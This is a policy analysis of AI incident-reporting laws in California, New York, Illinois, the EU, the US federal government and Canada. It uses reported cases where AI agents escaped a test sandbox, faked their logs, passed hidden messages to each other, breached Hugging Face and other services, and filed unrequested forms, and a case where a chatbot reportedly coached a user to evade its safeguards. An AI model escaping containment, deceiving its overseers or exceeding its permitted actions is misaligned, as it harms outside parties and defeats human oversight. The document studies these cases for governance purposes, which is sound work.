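Under the July wording, the developer in the hospital case would have had to report it, because the model assisted in a cyberattack. The committee also proposed a fifth category, requiring a report when a model first reached a danger threshold that its developer had set. This would have warned the state before anything went wrong, but it was also dropped.

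Halving the casualty threshold made the law stricter, but the other changes in the table narrowed it. For instance, suppose an unsupervised agent stole $3 million from each of 400 companies over a year. The total of $1.2 billion would pass the threshold for a "scheme", but it might not for a "single incident", because the developer could count each theft as a separate incident.

New York's RAISE Act also began with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of the Californian text and keep some of New York's provisions. This lowered the threshold to 50. Both numbers are judgments about how large a disaster must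 be to count as catastrophic, and neither seems to be based on evidence about AI.

The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing of SB 53 to opponents' concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the sensitive information developers send to the state. These concerns are reasonable grounds for keeping the first report short and the information secure, but weaker grounds for waiting until someone is hurt, because a company usually knows more about a theft of its own weights than about what the thief did next.

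A better argument for requiring harm is that harm is easier to verify than risk, because an injury can be observed while "increased risk" is a matter of opinion. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". However, incident reports are one of the main ways a government collects evidence. According to SB 53's opening section, reporting should help the state respond if advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat". This suggests that legislators wanted an early warning, which the categories that require harm can't provide.

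Anthropic supported SB 53, although it conceded that no major legislation is perfect. It said the bill would make existing good practice compulsory and stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. Anthropic's support carries some weight because it would have to file the reports, but a company that already meets most of a law's requirements gives up little by endorsing it.

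Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but says it has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This gap affects reporting because the company itself decides whether a cyberattack had meaningful oversight or a model's help was expert-level, and the state may never learn of a decision not to report. The group also objects that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use.

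### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
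| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The event that triggers the reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. City & State New York (2025) describes the Californian rule as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely taken place. New York's legislators rejected that approach, along with the 15 days that Hochul had proposed, and required a report once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A developer can therefore investigate for weeks before California's 15 days begin, but in New York it would probably have to report before it is certain.

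New York's law has a small drafting gap. The reporting deadline runs from a determination or a reasonable belief, but the law doesn't specify that the earlier one applies. Another provision does include the phrase "whichever occurs earlier", so a company might argue that it can wait for a determination, though legislators clearly intended otherwise. The Illinois rule avoids this problem by mentioning only reasonable belief, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

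The 24-hour duty applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and the report goes to an appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police. The committee's September analysis illustrates the duty with a developer that detects that its model has helped someone to develop a bioweapon, but the law doesn't clearly require a report in that case. If nobody has yet released the bioweapon, there has been no harm, so under the text there is no critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its developer.

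A first report can be very short. The states' reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. No item covers whether a person misused the model or a safeguard failed, though the reasons the event qualifies will often show this. Under the EU's Code, developers give far more detail about causes, but in later reports.

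Members of the public can also file reports, through the same confidential portal as developers, on the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public.

California and New York exempt developers' incident reports from public-records requests, and the Illinois draft does the same. The public gets an annual summary without company names. California must produce this summary from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and, under the draft, Illinois from January 2029. If only one or two incidents qualify in a year, the summary may have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous. Officials can share the incident reports with other parts of government.

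An exemption from public-records requests doesn't protect a company from being sued. New York's law partly addresses this risk by preserving a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this as the governor's attempt to soften the liability that reporting might bring. The provision is sensible for misuse because a developer can report that a terrorist used its model and still blame the terrorist, so it has less reason to deny that the incident was reportable.

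Only California's duty is in force in December 2026, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws together set a de facto national standard because developers of these models operate nationwide. From January 2027, a developer covered by all three will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline. Illinois's requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits start in January 2028.

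### The federal position

No general federal rule makes developers disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, according to the September 2026 Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Some older laws happen to cover AI incidents. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people of certain breaches of personal data. In the hospital case, these laws might require the hospitals' supplier to report the attack, but they would not normally apply to the AI developer, because nobody broke into its systems.

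The White House began to build a reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had taken several actions nobody requested. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

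The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer understands the task force's remit to include jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards, so the process could cover misuse that the state laws miss. But no general statute backs the demand, so it depends largely on companies' cooperation. It also isn't clear whether "immediately" means after an incident happens or after the company detects it. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company didn't detect this until late September.

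A day after Michael's appointment, the federal agencies NIST, NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity) issued voluntary advice for companies that train or test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices, including notifying the government. It defines a "control incident" as a significant, uninstructed action by an agent that undermines its operator's limits or human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The definition doesn't require harm to an outsider, and Hoefer adds that the agencies want to hear about near misses too.

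The agencies' test distinguishes misuse from autonomous action more clearly than the state laws do. It depends on whether anyone instructed the act, while the states' test for cyberattacks depends on whether anyone supervised it, so the two can give opposite results.

| Hypothetical cyberattack | No meaningful human oversight (state laws)? | Uninstructed (federal practices)? |
|---|---|---|
| A person directs every step | No | No |
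| A person orders the attack and leaves the agent alone | Probably yes | No |
| An agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page | Probably yes | No |
| An agent attacks while doing a harmless task | Yes | Yes |

Neither test covers the attack that a person directs throughout. The states also require enormous damage before a cyberattack qualifies as a catastrophic risk, so the visa applications would not be reportable as a catastrophic risk. They do look like a control incident under the federal definition.

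The voluntary practices could gain some legal force through state law. All three state laws let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" that the state has approved as at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this route but doesn't follow the federal document breaks state law. The October practices would be unlikely to win approval, because their definition of a control incident leaves out deliberate help with weapons, which the states cover. They would face another obstacle in Illinois, where the draft law accepts only federal rules that also require independent audits.

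Later federal guidance may be broader. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting where more than 400 participants examined attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general advice on cybersecurity incidents and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. By contrast, the voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September covers how companies govern themselves, including internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

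Congress has not passed any of the three main proposals before it in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which again treats autonomous action differently from misuse. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's reporting duty could continue alongside any of them.

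Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". This would fill the largest gap in the state laws on autonomous action, because companies would have to report such behaviour even if it had injured no one. It would do less about misuse, since a model that helps a gang attack a hospital may not be evading oversight.

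## Was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face reportable?

In July 2026, six months after California's SB 53 took effect, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. No person had told them to, and nobody was physically hurt. The largest gap in state law concerns autonomous AI actions that injure no one, and lawyers have argued about the case since.

### What happened

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of very difficult exercises to measure how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so the results would be accurate, and it had confined the models to a test environment without internet access.

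OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out of that environment, exchanged messages they were not supposed to be able to send, and searched online for the answers to the exercises. From about 10 July they entered Hugging Face's systems to look for those answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

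Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with its public models and had informed law enforcement. It knew that the attacker was an AI agent but not whose it was. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its models as the source. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

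The models acted autonomously. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only inside the test. At one point an agent hesitated because the target was a real company. It carried on without permission from any person, after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

### The state-law definition, element by element

Only California's law was in force in July, but the same breach in 2027 would raise the same questions in New York and Illinois.

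Arnold and Llerena quickly rule out the three categories that require harm. Nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. Loss of control comes closest, because agents that leave their test environment and attack another company seem to be out of control. But that category also requires a death or a bodily injury. If the same agents had disabled a clinic's computers and injured one patient, OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

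That leaves deception of the developer, which has three elements, and all three must be present.

The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, since the models had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But one could also argue that the models had simply used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that provided better evidence. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. Faking a log is a fairly plain attempt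 to mislead whoever reads it, so this element now looks easier to establish than in July.

The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading fits the words better because "this behavior" refers to deception, while OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking on set exercises. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, a developer could avoid reporting almost any deception by a model it was still testing.

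The last element is the hardest to satisfy. The deception has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and Arnold and Llerena think a breach with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of a disaster that kills more than 50 people. They accept that autonomous hacking makes a model's actions more consequential, but point out that most capability improvements do the same.

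One can reasonably argue that the breach was reportable. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both kinds of conduct. Only the harm was too small. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Still, a company could accept all of this and doubt that the breach made 50 deaths materially more likely, and the law gives no baseline for measuring the increase.

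On the evidence available by September, the breach was arguably reportable in California. A legal duty that only arguably applies is not much use, because the developer decides first whether it must report, and has little reason to say yes when the answer is unclear.

California's officials took a firmer view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, the state office that receives the reports, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but an autonomous attack by an unreleased model is not a routine incident. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, when there was much less public evidence on deception. His statement shows how the office interprets the law, but that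 interpretation would not bind a court.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was well known that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. So legislators had set the reporting threshold above any incident they knew of. The wording they dropped in 2025 would probably have covered the breach, because it included any deception of the developer and any loss of control that damaged property. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered it too. OpenAI's leadership opposed SB 1047 but has since called for strengthening SB 53.

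Even under a broader law, it would be hard to establish when OpenAI discovered the incident. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before any of them entered Hugging Face. The managers who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. METR and Redwood could not determine what the company knew and when, because their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July and they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated or fixed the problem.

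### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, contrasts this with California's position, but adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with each other.

Bastians and Herbosch think the AI Act required a report of this breach but might not require one for the next. The main doubts are about the type of harm and the status of the model.

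The breach does not clearly fall under any of the Act's four harms. Nobody was hurt, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and copying test answers is not obviously serious harm to property. If the agents read customers' personal data, they arguably breached EU rules protecting fundamental rights. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether any customer data was affected. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers the breach much more clearly because it makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable in themselves. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were involved, so the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on about 25 July.

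The model's status is more contentious. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy, that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. The model mainly responsible was an internal one in an internal test, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters points out that this leaves a gap in the rules at the stage where it matters most, since companies run their most demanding tests before release.

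But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that lawyers are unsure how this limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test. "Real-world testing" more naturally describes a planned trial. However, the law presumably covers such trials because they expose outsiders to risk, and an escaped model does too.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach may strengthen the case for a duty to report. OpenAI distinguished Sol from its "pre-release" model, so Sol was presumably already on the market. If so, the exemption for unreleased models would not cover what Sol's agents did, even if it covered everything else. A future breach could easily involve only an internal model. If that model stole nothing except test answers and its developer had not signed the Code, a lawyer could reasonably argue that no report was due.

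In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, so it has not accepted that these events are outside its powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as the first test of the office's enforcement, though they are not a finding that anyone broke the law. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, adds that the office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. The word "voluntarily" counts against the view that OpenAI was performing a legal duty, but it seems to be the outlet's word and not the Commission's.

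In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had sent no official incident report on a separate event known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an event has to be to be reportable.

### Three later disclosures

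Companies disclosed three more cases of autonomous action in September and October.

| Event | Known harm | Who learned of it, and when | Did a reporting duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents posted on a public wiki in spring 2026 | About 18,000 unwanted posts | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and told the EU on an undisclosed date | Doubtful in the EU; apparently not in California |
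| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 | Minor direct effects, according to the prime minister | The Australian government, in September | No AI-specific duty is apparent |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete US visa applications in May and August 2026 | None that is known; officials processed none of them | Anthropic told the US government and disclosed the episode in October | Apparently not |

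The wiki was a dormant German-language site that the agents used for two months to message one another. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nobody has shown measurable harm, and OpenAI's leadership knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it. The Commission will not say when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay".

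*AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) compares the wiki with each of the Act's four harms and finds that only property damage could arguably apply. A neglected website full of agents' messages is far from serious harm to property. This is a consultant's reading, not a regulator's, but it is hard to fault.

OpenAI may have had two reasons to report anyway. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that the Code made reporting safer by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more about misaligned models, so relying on a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Both explanations are plausible, but an authority could not rely much on either to get reports from a company with no reputation to repair.

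The Medicare breach involved a data portal for Australia's public health insurance. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". This appears to be the Australian case mentioned earlier, in which the developer took 54 days to detect what its agent had done and another 44 to disclose it. California's 15-day deadline did not apply, because nobody seems to have suffered a bodily injury. If it had applied from the date of detection, OpenAI would have had to report by 26 August, about a month before it did. In 2025, Wei and Heim did not count Australia among the jurisdictions with compulsory AI incident reporting. Ordinary data-breach law might still have required a notice, depending on whose records the agent reached.

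Hoefer reports that the State Department's systems were never compromised in the visa case. The federal practices on control incidents did not yet exist when Anthropic disclosed the case, and they are voluntary. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report the false tip that another of its models had sent them.

### Misuse, harm and a handful of cases

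No customer misused a model in any of these four cases, but for five days the Hugging Face breach looked like misuse. In its disclosure, Hugging Face considered two possibilities for what powered the attacker's agents, "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one", and each would normally imply a human attacker. Only OpenAI had the records to show otherwise, and it had not yet connected them to the breach. If a law had made the first report depend on whether a person directed the attack, Hugging Face could not have completed it correctly. A victim could still report the intrusion first and the cause later.

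Requiring actual harm was a bigger problem than any distinction between misuse and autonomous action. The damage to Hugging Face was modest largely because the agents were looking for test answers. With the same access, agents pursuing another goal could have done far more damage. Whether a breach meets a harm threshold therefore depends partly on the agents' goal, but an authority trying to anticipate the next breach needs to know what the agents were able to do.

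The late-May warning supports the same conclusion. An agent had reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent this, which was a clear near miss. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, somebody there would have had to ask what the agents were doing in order to write the report, though the duty by itself would not have stopped the later attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

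The argument for a lower reporting threshold is much stronger for Hugging Face than for the other three cases. Reports of twenty unprocessed forms or a spammed wiki are useful to researchers, but a state office that received a report of every event that size might soon stop reading them carefully. Cal OES's concern about volume is reasonable, but Hugging Face was a poor case in which to raise it.

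A lower threshold also would not help with incidents the developer doesn't notice. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, and outside researchers found the wiki. GovAI observes that the public has learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators, not through mandatory reports.

There are only four cases, all from two companies, and they are not a random sample. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar disclosure by Google, whose Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a security test. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not mean that nothing had happened to them. Nobody can calculate how often such events occur, or how many reports a lower threshold would generate, without knowing how many tests the companies ran or how many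 escapes they missed.

The cases also show almost nothing about how the laws handle deliberate misuse, because no user set out to cause harm. None of them injured anyone, so they cannot show whether harm-based triggers work when people are hurt. No court has ruled on any of them. The only official interpretation of SB 53 so far came from Cal OES in August, before the fullest account of the breach was public.

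## When must a company report a dangerous user?

No user set out to hurt anyone in the incidents that tested the frontier laws in 2026. When a user does, the company usually reports it, if at all, through channels that governments built for crime. The report is about a person and goes to the police or an organisation that works with them. It may be due before any harm has happened. It doesn't have to explain how the model behaved, so an AI regulator may learn nothing from it.

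### Child sexual abuse material

The strictest of these duties concerns children. US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking once they become aware of it on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes them available to police. The duty has no severity threshold, so a single image is enough. But the law doesn't require companies to search for such material.

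NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some link to generative AI. Most of those provide little information about misuse, because Amazon's AI division filed more than 1.1 million of them after detecting suspected material in training data. Amazon's reports contained nothing that would help police find an offender or a victim. More than 182,000 other reports involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

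OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, so neither figure is a count of offenders. The rise could also reflect more users or better detection.

A trigger this broad produces many reports that police can't use. At twelve companies, four of them AI businesses, more than half of the reports didn't include enough information to show where the offence took place, though NCMEC says Amazon's AI division and xAI improved markedly in early 2026. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports as urgent, or one in 400. The system copes with the rest because NCMEC, a specialist organisation, sorts them before they reach local police.

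### Threats to life in the EU

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers violence more generally. If a hosting service learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them the relevant information it has. The crime may have already happened, be under way or be likely to happen, and it doesn't have to be imminent.

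It is less clear whether the article covers chatbots. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot that saves conversations for users to reopen arguably does this, and it shouldn't matter that the model wrote half of each conversation, since the duty depends on what the company has learned about a crime. The counterargument is that storage is incidental to a service whose main purpose is to generate answers. That argument is stronger for a chatbot that keeps no history.

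OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows that its Irish subsidiary reports under the Act. This doesn't settle whether Article 18, which covers hosting services, applies, because the Act's transparency duties also bind intermediaries that don't host anything. No EU court seems to have decided the issue. A cautious company would assume that Article 18 applies, at least to saved chats.

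China's rules are broader as written. The Future of Life Institute describes a 2023 measure that requires providers of generative AI to report misuse by users to the authorities, with no mention of a threat to life.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

Neither the United States nor Canada has a comparable general duty to report threats of violence, so AI companies there write their own rules. OpenAI's rule came under scrutiny after an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Five of the dead were students at the town's secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

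OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio, a Vancouver station, that its threshold for telling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

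How the company reached that decision is disputed. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact Canadian police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, also reports an allegation, which OpenAI denies, that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police.

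The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). O'Leary says OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public, and passed that on too. The provincial government says OpenAI's representatives didn't mention the attacker's use of ChatGPT at a prearranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting.

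The reviewers may have applied the rule correctly. An attack eight months away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense, so a rule that requires imminence will exclude it no matter how alarming the conversation is. This suggests the fault lies more in the rule than in the reviewers. They didn't know what would happen in February, and other users who wrote similar things presumably hurt nobody.

There may also have been a fault in the model. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. If the report is accurate, this was a safeguard failure as well as misuse. A police referral in 2025 might have led officers to the attacker, but it would not necessarily have told any regulator that the model was coaching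 users to evade its own limits. (Eight deaths are also far below the casualty threshold in the American frontier laws.)

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI now consults mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases and no longer requires a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers the case. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it closed in June 2025. OpenAI promised the Canadian government a direct point of contact for police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

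The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun to revise its criteria before the attack. The revision did not affect an account that OpenAI had already closed. A company that lowers its threshold should probably review accounts it recently banned but decided not to refer, though OpenAI does not commit to this in the letter.

The basic standard has changed less than the criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" and says reviewers apply it flexibly. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a flexible reading of "imminent" differs from dropping the word.

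OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but its announcement gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that the announcement gave no baseline and that regular reports will begin in early 2027. The numbers aren't yet much help in judging the threshold for referral, which would require knowing how many accounts the reviewers considered and how many referrals the police thought worth pursuing.

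### What Canada has proposed

As of 5 December 2026, Canada's Parliament had not passed a law in response. The main proposal is a government bill from June, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which would regulate large social media services and chatbots through a new Digital Safety Commission. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

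Section 17 would make the Commission issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This wording doesn't require the risk to be imminent and, on its face, sets a much lower standard than OpenAI's. However, it only describes the content the guidelines must cover. The Commission would decide when a company should report such content, and it could make imminence a condition. The guidelines also wouldn't impose a duty, so a company that ignored them would not obviously break the law.

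The bill's disclosure requirements are firmer. Each chatbot company would have to tell the Commission what criteria, "if any", it uses for police referrals, how many referrals it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances and other details that could prejudice a criminal investigation. These disclosures would supply some of the figures missing from OpenAI's announcement.

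The bill limits what the police would receive in two other ways. It doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content, so the guidelines would matter most for companies that already do. It would make social media companies keep content that incites violence for a year after removing it, but it has no such rule for chatbot companies. After an attack, investigators may want the conversations from a chatbot account that the company closed months earlier.

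British Columbia separately sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, but Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough.

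| Rule | What sets off a report | Who receives it | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual exploitation | Awareness of suspected abuse material, enticement or trafficking | NCMEC | Yes |
| Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a past, present or likely crime that threatens life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Yes, for hosting services |
| OpenAI's policy | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Police | No |
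| Canada's Bill C-34 | Circumstances that the Commission would choose, where someone may kill or seriously injure another person | RCMP | No; guidelines under a bill that is not yet law |

### How many harmless users would a detector flag?

The child-protection rules can use a low reporting threshold partly because an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a conversation about violence is evidence only of what someone might do. Very few people who have such conversations go on to hurt anyone, so even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people.

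Consider an example with invented numbers. A chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence. Software flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else, and human reviewers read every flagged conversation. Under a strict standard, the reviewers refer 80% of the flagged planners and 0.5% of the flagged harmless users to the police. A looser standard raises those shares to 90% and 5%.

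| | Planning violence | Harmless | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 90 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| Referred under the strict standard | 72 | about 500 | 1 in 8 |
| Referred under the looser standard | 81 | about 5,000 | 1 in 63 |

The software wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless users, yet more than 99.9% of the people it flags are harmless. Human review greatly reduces that share, but at ten minutes per conversation it would take about a hundred people working full-time for a month.

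The last two rows show that lowering the threshold identifies nine more planners but also gets about 4,500 more harmless people reported to the police, or 500 for each extra planner. Some readers will think that worthwhile if each planner might kill eight people. But police forces would have to deal with about nine times as many referrals, most of them mistaken, and might give each one less attention.

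Real error rates could be much better or worse than these, and OpenAI hasn't published its own. "Harmless" is also a crude category, because it includes people in serious trouble who would benefit from a visit, though perhaps not from a police officer.

### Should companies refer more users to the police?

The case for a lower threshold is that a company's reviewer sees only the conversation, while the police may already have a record of threats against a former partner or know that there are guns in the house. Combined with that information, a worrying but vague conversation could reveal a serious danger. If the company waits until the conversation alone proves an imminent danger, nobody will connect the two. Users also have little reason to tell a chatbot the date of an attack, so a test of imminence may mainly identify the least careful of them.

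Privacy is the most general objection. People tell chatbots things they would tell no one else, and most don't expect an officer to read them. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect. An opinion article in the Epoch Times, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions*, warns that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue will shape how companies behave. Such a company would probably refer too many people, because it could be penalized for failing to report an attack, while users would be harmed by its mistaken referrals.

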